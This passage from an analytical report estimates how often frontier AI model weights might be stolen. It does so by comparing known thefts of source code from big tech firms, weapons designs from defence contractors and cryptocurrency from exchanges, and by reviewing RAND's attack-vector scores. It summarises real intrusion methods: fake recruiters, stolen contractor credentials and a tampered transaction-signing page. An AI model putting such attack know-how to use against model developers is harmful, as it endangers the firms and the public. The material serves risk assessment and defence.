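- One campaign against one firm counts as one theft.

Anyone who writes such a rule in 2026 already knows about many of the thefts, so hindsight could have shaped the definition of theft. Hindsight has much less influence on the list of firms, because their market values in January 2015 are on record.

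Excluding telephone companies, the ten were Apple, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Facebook, Oracle, Samsung Electronics, Intel, IBM and Amazon. An analyst who classified Amazon (worth about $144 billion) as a retailer would replace it with Cisco (about $142 billion). Cisco's 2022 breach would not add a theft to the count, because the company said the only data taken was one employee's folder of files, according to Cyber Daily.

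At least three thefts meet every condition: those from Microsoft in 2020, Samsung in 2022 and Google in 2022–23. Nvidia, which was worth only about $11 billion at the start of 2015, is outside the panel, as are F5 and Anthropic. The 2009 theft from Google came too early, as did the theft of file-system code from IBM by Xu Jiaqiang, a former developer who left the company in 2014 and pleaded guilty in 2017.

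Three thefts from ten firms over 11.9 years (119 firm-years) is a rate of 0.025 thefts per firm-year, which gives a 2.5% chance of at least one theft from a given firm in a given year. With a Jeffreys prior, the 90% interval for the rate is 0.009 to 0.059.

The central figure is close to the 2.7% from the AI developers' own clean record, but only by coincidence, since that earlier figure came entirely from the half a theft that the Jeffreys prior adds. The real improvement is in the interval, whose upper end is between six and seven times its lower end, compared with nearly a thousand times for the earlier interval.

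Even so, the interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that thefts are independent, but Lapsus$ attacked several large firms within a few weeks using the same methods. One capable group can commit several thefts in a short time, and arresting its members can end the series.

### How far the rate moves

| Way of counting | Thefts | Firm-years | Rate per firm-year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
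| The rule above | 3 | 119 | 0.025 | 0.009–0.059 |
| Nvidia replaces IBM | 4 | 119 | 0.034 | 0.014–0.071 |
| Access without confirmed copying counts | 5 | 119 | 0.042 | 0.019–0.083 |
| Subsidiaries count | 5 | 119 | 0.042 | 0.019–0.083 |
| Insiders who took car or chip files count | 6 | 119 | 0.050 | 0.025–0.094 |
| Access, subsidiaries and these insiders all count | 10 | 119 | 0.084 | 0.049–0.14 |
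| Only five well-known victims | 5 | 60 | 0.084 | 0.038–0.17 |

Replacing IBM with Nvidia adds a theft to the panel and removes a firm that had none. Nvidia's statement did not mention source code, so counting this theft also relies on the London case. The swap looks harmless because Nvidia is now worth many times as much as IBM, and anyone listing big technology firms today would include it. The effect is much larger with a panel of Google, Microsoft, Samsung, Nvidia and F5, whose rate is more than three times that of the fixed panel. The only reason to group these five is that they are known victims.

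Counting access as well as theft adds Microsoft's intrusions of 2022 and 2024, so Microsoft accounts for three of the five events. Microsoft may have worse security, or it may publish more about its intrusions than Oracle or Alibaba does. An estimate of weight theft should probably exclude cases of access alone, since an intruder who has only looked at a repository can't run a model from it.

The main rule leaves out subsidiaries because many of them run their own networks. Including them adds Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service, which confirmed in 2021 that an intruder had exposed documents from its source code repository. It also adds Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, which found in 2022 that an attacker had downloaded private repositories belonging to npm, GitHub's service for distributing software packages.

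The extra insiders are Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project in 2015, Xiaolang Zhang, who took files from Apple's car project in 2018, and Varun Gupta, who kept thousands of Intel's files when he left in 2020. All three pleaded guilty to trade-secret offences. Courts in South Korea have also convicted former Samsung employees of passing on memory-chip technology, so the count of six is a minimum.

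These rates count only thefts that became public, so they estimate *d*λ rather than λ. If half of all code thefts become public, the main rate doubles to 0.05, and if a quarter do, it rises to 0.10. The Board complained of "chronic underreporting" by companies, and the silence of most of the firms Google mentioned in 2010 suggests that *d* is well below 1 for state attackers. Lapsus$ probably raises the average *d*, since it announced its own crimes.

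### How code differs from weights

Source code is a good comparison for weights mainly because the firms that hold them are similar. Google is in the panel and also builds frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon host other developers' models. Large technology firms and AI developers use the same kinds of login systems and contractors. Lapsus$ entered Nvidia through contractors' accounts, and the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 reportedly relied on a contractor's access too. According to Microsoft, Lapsus$ also searched public code repositories for credentials left there by mistake, and a similar lapse happened at xAI.

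But code is much easier to reach than weights. Thousands of programmers need it to do their jobs, and copies sit on their laptops as well as on central servers. Microsoft said in December 2020 that it lets employees view source code across the company and assumes that attackers know the code. It repeated in 2022 that it "does not rely on the secrecy of code as a security measure". A developer of frontier models does need to keep its weights secret. Far fewer employees need to copy the weights, so a thief who takes over a random employee's account is much less likely to reach them. Code is also small, so its theft is harder to notice.

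Thieves can also use part of a firm's code. In all three thefts on the panel, the thief seems to have taken only some of the firm's code, and that was enough to look for security flaws, embarrass the company or pitch a business plan. Weight theft, as defined here, requires a complete copy. By that standard, the panel's count of code thefts might well be zero.

Model weights, however, are more valuable to a thief than source code, which often needs the victim's servers, data and engineers to be useful. A state might therefore try much harder to get the weights of a leading model than it tried to get parts of Microsoft Exchange's source code. We can't estimate how much harder from past thefts of source code, because those thieves were after something less valuable.

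Of these cases, Ding's came closest to the theft of model weights. He had access to Google's AI systems and a reason to want a rival product, and he went unnoticed for more than a year. Google had already announced PaLM, its leading language model, when he began. But the charges concerned chips and the software that runs them, not model weights. Perhaps he could not access the weights, or his start-up, which planned to sell computing systems, had no use for them.

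## What do thefts of weapons designs from defence contractors show?

Weapons designs, like model weights but usually unlike source code, are often targets for foreign states that want something a rival can build and they can't. The same motive led the Soviet Union to place spies in the Manhattan Project. The best-known cases since 2007 are intrusions into the networks of Pentagon weapons contractors. Officials have blamed most of these intrusions on China, which denies responsibility.

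### Su Bin and the C-17

In the best-documented case, a Chinese businessman named Su Bin pleaded guilty. He owned Lode-Tech, a tiny firm that specialised in aircraft cable harnesses, according to Kidwell's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*. His industry contacts helped him identify who held valuable data, and Chinese military officers did the hacking.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced* describes how Su and the officers divided the work. Su told the officers which people, companies and technologies to target. One officer emailed Su lists of files that the officer could access, and Su chose which to steal and translated some of them into Chinese. They also wrote reports for a department of the Chinese army's General Staff on the value of what they had stolen. Su also hoped to make money from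 the data. He pleaded guilty in March 2016, and a judge in California sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

The main target was the C-17, a large military transport plane made by Boeing. The group claimed to have taken 630,000 files on it, totalling 65 gigabytes (Sciutto, 2019, *The Shadow War*). The group also stole data on the F-22 and F-35, two stealth fighters made by Lockheed Martin. The Register (2014) reported that the criminal complaint covered 32 American projects in all, though investigators put the F-22 material at only 220 megabytes.

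Accounts differ on how long the hackers had access to Boeing. Sciutto writes that the intrusion went undiscovered for three years, while Security Affairs dates the attacks to between January and March 2010 and puts the access at about a year. Both could be right if the copying stopped long before anyone noticed it. An FBI affidavit from June 2013, which appears in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Exhibit C to Defendant's Motion for Bail Pending Appeal* (2017), is consistent with this. The agent who swore it had been working on the investigation only since autumn 2012 and was still trying to find out whether an insider had taken the C-17 data.

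Only a complete copy counts as weight theft, so it matters how much of the C-17's documentation the hackers got. According to the affidavit, a Boeing engineer told the FBI that the aircraft had about 113,000 different parts, with around six documents for each, which makes roughly 680,000 documents. If the 630,000 stolen files were all different documents from this set, the hackers had about 93% of it. The true share could be much lower, because the 630,000 figure is the hackers' own claim and the files also included maintenance manuals.

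A country that steals a full set of drawings still has to build the aircraft. Kidwell writes that the C-17 data, much of it unclassified, allowed China to reverse-engineer many components and save time on research and testing. American officers nevertheless described China's own transport plane to Sciutto as a cheap facsimile. A stolen model doesn't have to be rebuilt, so a state that spent years stealing C-17 data would have at least as much reason to spend years stealing a frontier model.

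### The F-35 and the Pentagon's list

Hackers got into the F-35 programme in 2007. The public learned of it in April 2009, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the hackers had copied several terabytes of design and electronics data through the networks of two or three contractors. They didn't reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection.

A much longer list became public in May 2013, when the *Washington Post* obtained a copy. It came from the confidential version of a report on cyber threats by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. IDGA's *Report Lists U.S. Weapons System Designs Hit by Chinese Cyber Spies* reproduces the list, which has 29 entries under "designs", including the F-35, the C-17, the Patriot missile and the V-22 aircraft, and a second set of technologies, some as vague as "software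 code".

The list is weaker evidence than a court case. Military and industry officials accused China of stealing the designs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. weapons systems compromised* (2013), but the Defense Science Board did not. *Major U.S. Weapons Compromised By Chinese Hackers, Report Warns* (Martinez, Meek and colleagues, 2013) reports that a US official confirmed the list and said the hackers had got in through private contractors' networks. But it describes the designs as "at least partially compromised", and the official could not say how far the hackers had got. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the intrusions had eroded America's technological edge.

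### A Navy contractor in 2018

In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. The data included plans for a supersonic missile that submarines could fire at ships, and the Navy's library on electronic warfare for submarines. The contractor kept the data on an unclassified network, although officials said it would count as classified when combined. Officials would not name the contractor, according to The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a large company or a small supplier.

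### Years before anyone outside knew

| Case | What the hackers took | From whom | Time inside | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35, 2007 | Several terabytes, according to press reports | Two or three contractors | Unclear | About 2 years |
| C-17, from about 2010 | 630,000 files, by the hackers' count | Boeing, the main contractor | 1 to 3 years | 3 years for the theft, 4½ for the details |
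| Defense Science Board list | Parts of 29 designs | Private contractors | Unclear | Up to a decade |
| Navy contractor, 2018 | 614 gigabytes | Unnamed contractor | Breaches over two months | About 4 months |

The long delays in the table make AI developers' clean record weaker evidence of a low theft rate. If a state's theft of a model took as long to come to light as the details of the C-17 case, the public would know on 4 December 2026 only about thefts from before June 2022. The four leading developers had accumulated only about two firm-years between them by then. With the F-35's two-year delay, ten of the 18 firm-years would remain, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on the theft rate at 0.3 per firm-year instead of 0.17. With the C-17's delay, the limit would be about 1.4, which rules out almost nothing.

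The delay before a theft becomes public could also be shorter for AI. The Navy case reached the press within months because officials talked to reporters, and AI companies now attract far more attention than a maker of submarine equipment did in 2018. However, an AI developer that discovers a theft may have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

The public record also depends on whom the police can catch. Canadian officers arrested Su in 2014 on an American warrant, and most of what outsiders know about his methods comes from the prosecution that followed. In March 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice charged 12 Chinese hackers-for-hire and officials. Ten of them, accused of targeting religious organisations, journalists and government agencies over several years, were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. Unless they are arrested, no court will hear the details of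 what they took.

Many thefts probably never become known. Bob Anderson, a former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, told Sciutto that the bureau's cyber division is aware of perhaps 10% or less of intrusions like Su's. This is one official's guess rather than a count, but it suggests that the disclosure share *d* is very low for attackers of this kind, since the public hears about only some of the cases the FBI knows of.

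### What share of programmes lost something?

None of these cases gives a rate by itself, because nobody knows how many of the Pentagon's tens of thousands of suppliers the hackers tried. For the largest weapons programmes, though, the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Summary Tables* (2013) provides a fixed list, with the cost of 78 major programmes at the end of 2012. Officials drew up the list for budget purposes, so being hacked had no effect on whether a programme appeared on it.

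Fourteen of the 78 programmes on the Pentagon's list (18%) match a design listed by the Defense Science Board. They are the F-35, the V-22, the P-8A patrol aircraft, the F/A-18 fighter and its electronic-warfare version, the Global Hawk drone, the Black Hawk helicopter, the Littoral Combat Ship, the missile defence system, three missiles (the Patriot PAC-3, the AMRAAM and the Standard Missile-6), and two stages of an Army communications network. The C-17 is not on the Pentagon's list because its production was almost over, so the count excludes the best-proven theft.

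The two lists use different names, so matching them takes some judgement. A looser rule would also count programmes that use a listed component. The T700 engine powers helicopters in five more programmes, and the Navy's new aircraft carrier uses a launch system listed among the technologies. Adding these six programmes raises the share to 20 of 78, or 26%.

The share is much higher by cost, as the fourteen programmes accounted for 49% of the $1.66 trillion total. The F-35 made up almost half of the fourteen programmes' cost, but even without it, the others were 17% of the remaining programmes and 33% of the remaining cost. The hackers seem to have got into expensive programmes more often than cheap ones. An average theft rate across all programmes may therefore be too low for the most valuable designs, and the same could be true of the leading AI models.

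To turn the share into a rate, an analyst needs a period. Clayton (2013), in *Chinese cyberattacks hit key US weapons systems. Are they still reliable?*, wrote that hackers had accessed the files during the past decade. A programme counts once however often it loses data, so the share of programmes hit over ten years should equal 1 − exp(−10 × rate). Solving this for 14 out of 78 gives

−ln(1 − 14/78) / 10 = 0.020

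thefts per programme-year. If the hackers did all their work in the five years before the report, the rate doubles to 0.040. The looser matching rule gives 0.030 over ten years and 0.059 over five.

These rates are per programme, and estimating a rate per firm-year, the unit used for AI developers, needs a stronger assumption. The five largest American defence contractors at the time were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, General Dynamics, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, and each led at least one of the fourteen programmes. If each lost at least one design in the decade, there were at least five thefts in 50 firm-years, a rate of 0.10, which is four times the 0.025 found for source code. This counts a design stolen from a supplier as a loss to the main contractor, just as a model stolen from a cloud company would count as a loss to its developer.

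The figure of 0.10 could be badly wrong in either direction. Every firm in the group lost something, so the data can't set an upper limit on the rate. The count is a minimum because a firm that hackers robbed six times counts only once. The Defense Science Board could list only compromises that somebody had noticed, and its list stops in 2013.

However, nearly all these thefts may have been partial. If only one in five yielded a complete design, the rate would fall to 0.02. Nobody knows the proportion, since even in the C-17 case the evidence is a boast and an engineer's estimate. The advisers may also have listed programmes that had lost only a few minor documents, since their aim was to warn the Pentagon.

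The fourteen programmes are also not all independent cases. According to the FBI affidavit, someone logged in remotely as a Boeing administrator could reach every database that administrator managed, across all projects. One stolen login might therefore explain several entries on the list, including the P-8A and the F/A-18, both Boeing aircraft. The share would still be 18%, but it would be based on a few intrusions, and the share for another decade could easily be very different.

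### Are AI developers better defended?

Some defence contractors were easy targets, so one could argue that these rates are too high for AI. One senior military official said in 2013 that contractors often didn't know they had been hacked until the FBI told them. In March 2025 a Massachusetts contractor, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its security. It had reported a security score of 104 to the Pentagon, on a scale from −203 to 110, but an outside consultant later put it at −142.

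But Boeing had defences that many companies still lack. According to the affidavit, it had always required two forms of identification for remote access, yet the hackers got in. In their own report, they described a network of 18 domains and 10,000 computers and wrote of "painstaking labor", according to a Security Affairs article on the complaint. The objection is therefore fair for small suppliers but much weaker for the C-17, although a network from 2010 is a poor guide to one from 2026. AI developers, including OpenAI and xAI, have also had security lapses.

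The usual reply to the objection is that suppliers are the weak point in both industries. There is good evidence for this in defence, where the F-35 hackers got in through contractors. Anderson recalled that Su would tell his contacts he wanted only one system from the F-35, not the whole aircraft. In AI, the Claude Mythos Preview case involved a contractor, and the Miqu case involved a customer.

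Weapons designs are easier to steal from suppliers than model weights are. A company that makes one part of a fighter needs the drawings for that part, so a patient thief can collect a design piece by piece from dozens of firms. A contractor who tests or uses an AI model usually only needs to send it questions, so it has no weights to steal. The developer and the cloud companies that run its models hold the complete copies of the weights. These are some of the best-defended firms in the world, though two of them, Microsoft and Google, have had source code stolen.

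The FBI affidavit briefly mentions a subcontractor that serviced the machines storing the C-17 files and had full control of their file system. Among the defence suppliers, this subcontractor's access is the closest parallel to a risk for model weights. If an AI developer or its cloud host gives an outside company the same control over the servers that hold its weights, a thief who breaks into that company can copy the entire model.

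## What do thefts of cryptocurrency show?

The details of Su Bin's thefts took years to become public, but large thefts of cryptocurrency usually become public within hours or days because the money moves on a ledger that anyone can read. An analyst can therefore count them and be fairly sure of missing few. It is harder to say what a theft of money implies about the theft of a model.

### Keys and signatures

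A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin or ether exists only as entries in a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers copy and check. Each entry belongs to an address. To move money from an address, someone has to sign the transfer with the address's private key, a secret number that is usually 32 bytes long. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, and no bank can reverse it.

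A thief can steal cryptocurrency by copying the key, or by getting the owner's staff or machines to sign a transfer, which doesn't require copying the key.

Many people leave their keys with a *custodial exchange*, a company that trades and stores cryptocurrency for its customers, so one firm may guard billions of dollars. Exchanges keep some of this money in hot wallets, whose signing systems are online so that customers can withdraw quickly. They keep the rest in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline.

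### Ronin, 2022

The company Sky Mavis runs the Ronin blockchain for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a *bridge*, which held their ether on the main Ethereum network while they used a matching token in the game. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators.

The thieves began by deceiving one employee. The Block reported, from unnamed sources, that people posing as recruiters approached Sky Mavis staff on LinkedIn and interviewed an engineer several times. The engineer then downloaded a PDF of a generous job offer, which installed spyware. The company was less specific in Ronin's *Back to Building*, where it blamed targeted phishing messages and said the employee had since left.

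The thieves used this access to take control of the four validators that Sky Mavis ran, one short of the five they needed. The Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, ran another. In November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf during a surge in traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the thieves used it to get the fifth signature.

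On 23 March 2022, hackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth one dollar) from Axie Infinity's Ronin Network in two transactions. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and did not notice for six days. It found out after a user tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity’s Ronin Network* (2022). In a statement quoted by UPI (2022), the FBI put the loss at $620 million and blamed two North Korean hacking groups, Lazarus Group and APT38.

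### Bybit, 2025

On about 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Within a week, the FBI had blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). The FBI calls the North Korean hacking behind the theft TraderTraitor.

Fortune (2026), citing the FBI, reported that the hackers compromised the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform Bybit used and stole the developer's credentials. The platform was Safe, which makes software for wallets that need several people's signatures. Investigators hired by Bybit found that someone had altered the web page its staff used to approve transfers. The page showed a routine payment out of a cold wallet. When Bybit's staff signed it, their signatures gave the thieves control of the wallet.

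Bybit had kept the keys offline and required several signatures, as security advisers recommend. Neither precaution prevented the theft, because all the signers relied on the same outside software to see what they were signing.

### Binance, 2026

In the largest theft so far, Binance, the world's biggest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* summarises the preliminary account that Binance published five days later. In June an employee downloaded a tampered installation file. Binance's security systems detected this, but the attackers had already learned which employees were responsible for the wallets. In September they used a fake job interview to persuade a developer to download a test project that contained malicious code. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to reach the devices of two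 more engineers. Nine days later they got into the service that signs Binance's transfers.

According to International Business Times UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?*, Binance has found no evidence that its private keys leaked. The thieves seem to have made the exchange's own system sign their transactions. The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor.

The same group had stolen $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024 after sending its target malicious code disguised as a pre-employment test, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack*. Attackers posed as recruiters in the Ronin, DMM and Binance cases. The method would suit an attack on AI developers, whose engineers are used to hearing from recruiters.

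### How much North Korea has stolen

Several companies trace stolen cryptocurrency and publish yearly totals that roughly agree. Chainalysis estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen $2.02 billion in 2025 by early December, out of about $3.4 billion stolen worldwide (Dawn, *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025*, 2025). Elliptic's estimate of North Korean thefts was already more than $2 billion by early October (Help Net Security, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*, 2026).

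*North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, estimates that North Korea stole $7.4 billion in 2026 up to 30 October, or 85% of all the cryptocurrency hackers stole in that time. Chainalysis put the share at almost 90%, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The year had looked quiet until the autumn. TRM had attributed only $643 million of thefts in the first six months to North Korea, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026*.

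The companies disagree much more about the number of thefts. Chainalysis attributed 47 thefts in 2024 to North Korea and reported a 74% fall in 2025, which would leave about 12. By early October 2025, Elliptic had linked more than thirty thefts that year to North Korea, in addition to Bybit. TRM counts 100 since 2017. The blockchain shows money leaving a victim, but analysts have to infer the thief's identity from how the money moves afterwards, which is probably harder for small thefts.

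The number of successful thefts matters more for estimating a theft rate than the total stolen or the thief's nationality. The five largest thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that TRM attributes to North Korea since 2017, so one theft can multiply a year's total but provide little evidence about the next year's risk.

The ledger also makes the disclosure share *d* close to 1 for large thefts. Customers and tracing companies watch the wallets of big exchanges, so an exchange that loses $100 million soon has to explain the loss. Chainalysis, quoted in PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025*, did warn that the known North Korean attacks of 2025 might be "only the most visible portion". That seems a bigger worry for small thefts, and for attackers who have got in but not yet taken anything. Even the huge Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days,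 but that is very short compared with the years that passed in the C-17 case.

### A rate for large exchanges

No source seems to publish how many years exchanges have been exposed to theft, so the list of firms here is an assumption. Rankings by trading volume don't settle which firms to include, because some exchanges have inflated their volumes. The list has ten exchanges that were well known at the start of 2021, namely Binance, Coinbase, Kraken, OKX, HTX (formerly Huobi), KuCoin, Bitfinex, Upbit, Bybit and FTX. The period runs from 1 January 2021 to 4 December 2026, except that FTX drops out at its bankruptcy in November 2022, which gives 55 firm-years. A theft counts if someone moved at least $100 million out of the exchange's own wallets without permission.

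At least three thefts qualify, from Bybit, Binance and FTX. FTX lost more than $400 million within a day of filing for bankruptcy. Three thefts in 55 firm-years give a rate of 0.054 per firm-year, or a 5.3% chance of at least one theft from a given exchange in a given year. With a Jeffreys prior, the 90% interval for the rate is 0.020 to 0.13.

The central rate for cryptocurrency is about twice the 0.025 found for source code, but thefts of code more often stay hidden, which may explain part of the gap.

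The choice of firms and dates affects the result, as it did for source code. Bitget, which lost more than $387 million in a theft it disclosed in October 2026, was a much smaller exchange in 2021 and is outside the panel. Replacing Bitfinex with Bitget would raise the rate to 0.073, but only someone who knew about the theft would make that swap. FTX might not belong in the panel, because it was collapsing at the time of its theft. Starting the panel a year earlier would add a theft of about $280 million from KuCoin in September 2020.

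| Way of counting | Thefts | Firm-years | Rate per firm-year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten large exchanges, from 2021 | 3 | 55 | 0.054 | 0.020–0.13 |
| Same, without FTX | 2 | 53 | 0.038 | 0.011–0.10 |
| Same, with Bitget instead of Bitfinex | 4 | 55 | 0.073 | 0.030–0.15 |
| Same, from 2020 | 4 | 65 | 0.061 | 0.026–0.13 |
| 100 exchanges, from 2021 | 8 | 588 | 0.014 | 0.007–0.023 |
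| 3,000 exchanges and platforms, first half of 2026, thefts over $100 million | 2 | 1,500 | 0.0013 | 0.0004–0.0037 |
| Same, thefts of any size | 207 | 1,500 | 0.14 | 0.12–0.15 |

These intervals are too narrow because the thefts aren't independent. The FBI attributes both the Bybit and the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, and both happened in the last two years. From January 2025 the panel had two thefts in 17 firm-years, or 0.12 per firm-year. This figure is a poor central estimate because a period that begins just before a famous theft will always look dangerous, but it is a reason to doubt that the rate has been steady since 2021.

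### Smaller exchanges and smart contracts

Including smaller exchanges lowers the rate. If there were 100 exchanges in all, a round number chosen for illustration, the extra 90 would add 533 firm-years and at least five thefts, from BitMart (2021), Poloniex (2023), DMM Bitcoin and WazirX (2024), and Bitget (2026). The rate would fall to 0.014, about a quarter of the rate for the large exchanges.

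Many small exchanges never held $100 million, so nobody could have stolen that much from them. Their lower rate of such thefts therefore doesn't show that they are safer. The hackers also seem to prefer large targets, as they did among American weapons programmes. For a developer whose model is among the most valuable in the world, the ten large exchanges are the better comparison.

TRM counted 207 cryptocurrency hacks of all sorts in the first half of 2026. If there were 3,000 exchanges and platforms to attack (another guess), the rate would be 0.14 thefts of any size per target per year. Only two of the 207, those of the platforms Drift and KelpDAO, are known to have cost more than $100 million, and counting only these gives a rate of 0.0013. The estimate therefore varies about a hundredfold depending on the size of theft that counts.

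The higher figure is a bad guide to weight theft because many of the attacks exploited mistakes in smart contracts. A thief who finds a flaw in a published program doesn't need to steal a secret or get inside a company. TRM classed only about 15% of the 207 hacks as compromises of infrastructure or operations, which are closer to what stealing weights would require. That is about 31 hacks, or 0.02 per platform-year using the same guess for the number of platforms.

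### Stealing money and stealing a capability

Thieves can turn stolen cryptocurrency into money at once. After the Binance theft, the attacker swapped $325 million of tokens that their issuers could freeze for $285 million of ether in nearly 20 minutes, according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). The attacker gave up only 12% of the value to get money that no company could freeze. Someone who steals a model has to use it or find a buyer who will trust an offer of stolen goods. The rate of cryptocurrency theft is therefore too high to use as an estimate for weight theft, especially by criminals.

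The need for computing power has a similar effect. A terabyte of weights has to be spread over several specialised AI chips, and serving many users takes far more. North Korea can spend stolen ether, but it would struggle to get the chips needed to make much use of a stolen model. Large technology companies and richer states already have data centres, so the cost of running the model would do little to deter them.

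Model weights are also harder to move than cryptocurrency. A private key is tiny, and a thief who controls the signing system does not even need to copy it. Most of the stolen money left Binance in about 20 minutes, whereas copying terabytes of weights can take many hours, which gives defenders more time to notice. Developers can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights, but an exchange must be able to send money out. Both differences again make the cryptocurrency rate too high as an estimate for weight theft.

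Another reason to lower the rate is that the Bybit and Binance thieves apparently never copied a private key. They got the owner's staff or machines to use it for them. The AI equivalent would be sending questions to a model through someone else's account, as the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview did, and that doesn't count as weight theft. Counting only copied secrets would remove both cases from the panel, leaving FTX at most. That would be too strict, though, because a signing device can be built never to reveal its key, while the servers that run a model normally load its weights into memory. An intruder who got as far into an AI developer's servers as the thieves got into Binance's might be able to copy the weights too.

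Partial thefts support the same conclusion. Binance held about $144 billion before the attack, according to International Business Times Australia's *Binance Hack Explained*, so the thieves took around 4% of its holdings. That was still a record theft, but 4% of a model's weights would be useless.

Other differences make the cryptocurrency rate too low an estimate for model weights. A thief can't hide the theft of $6 billion, and companies that issue some of the tokens began freezing them less than an hour after the Binance attack began. Those companies and other partners froze close to half the money. No company can freeze a copied file, and a state could use a stolen model for years without its developer finding out. The developer would then have no reason to close the security gap the thief used.

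Exchanges can also keep most of their assets offline, as Bybit tried to do, and expose only what customers may want to withdraw soon. A developer can keep an unreleased model offline, but to sell access to a model it has to keep complete copies on working servers, often in several data centres and sometimes at other companies.

The attackers also differ. American intelligence agencies believe that stolen cryptocurrency pays for North Korea's military, according to a letter from Senators Warren and Reed, and a heavily sanctioned country has an unusual need for cash. The rate of theft from exchanges therefore partly measures how hard North Korea is trying to get it. China's intelligence services, the main concern for AI developers, have not had the same reason to rob exchanges. They could put less effort into stealing weights than North Korea puts into stealing money, or much more, and the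 record of exchange thefts can't show which.

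## How have security reports and forecasters used past thefts?

Few writers on AI model theft have calculated a theft rate by dividing known thefts of similar assets by years of exposure. Security researchers mostly use past thefts to show that an attack method works. Forecasters publish probabilities but seldom explain how much past thefts influenced their estimates.

### RAND's 38 ways to steal a model

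Later reports, forecasts and betting markets have borrowed from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so and six were government security officials. The rest came from the security industry or specialised in insider threats.

The report lists 38 "attack vectors", meaning ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. A method went on the list if the researchers found a real attack, on any kind of digital system, in which it had worked. It also qualified if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said that real cases existed but were not public. According to the report, attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38.

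Under this rule, a method qualifies if it has worked once, however many times it has failed, and firms that were never robbed are left out. This suits RAND's purpose, since a security team needs to know what to defend against, but an analyst estimating the probability of theft also needs a denominator, such as the number of attempts or of firms that could have been robbed.

RAND also names organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. These cases are good evidence that spending doesn't guarantee safety, but they can't show how often such organisations lose something, because they include only victims. A panel of five well-known victims gave a misleading rate for source code for the same reason.

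### What the scores from 1 to 5 mean

RAND's experts rated how feasible each method was for five grades of attacker, called operational capacity 1 to 5 (OC1 to OC5). The grades differ mainly in money, time and staff. The budgets in the table come from Dean's (2025) summary of RAND's grades in *Security Forecast*. The last column roughly places thefts from earlier classes in these grades, based on what is known of the attackers.

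| Grade | Typical attacker | Budget and time | Past theft that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | Up to $1,000, several days | None counted here |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000, several weeks | Samsung's source code, 2022 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months | Google's AI files, 2022–23 |
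| OC4 | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Up to $10 million, about a year | C-17 designs, Bybit |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Up to $1 billion, several years | None clearly |

Each grade of attacker has a matching grade of defence. A company at security level 3 (SL3) can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers, and so on up to SL5.

The scores run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), and RAND used them to sort defences into levels. A defence against a particular method goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs defences against those eight only if it wants to stop states.

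Each score describes the likelihood that a single operation could carry out one method. A score of 4 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of theft or a high yearly risk. The scores are for an attack on an average technology company with only the security that everyone has (SL1), by the member of the attacker grade who is best at that method. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, but the thief may still need several other methods to get them out.

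Some of these choices raise the estimate and others lower it. A theft that needs four steps is less likely than any one of them, and a leading developer should be harder to steal from than an average company. But an attacker who fails with one method can try another, and many attackers may try. RAND notes that when many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score suggests.

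The number of operations per year is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that a state operation against a developer had a 20% chance of getting a complete copy of the weights. A developer that faced one every eight years would have an annual theft rate of 0.2/8 = 0.025, which happens to be the rate found for source code. A developer that faced two a year would have a rate of 0.4. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but gives no figure for how many target AI companies.

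RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion. They are not ordinary averages, since most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about states, so their judgement is least reliable for the attackers whose thefts are hardest to count.

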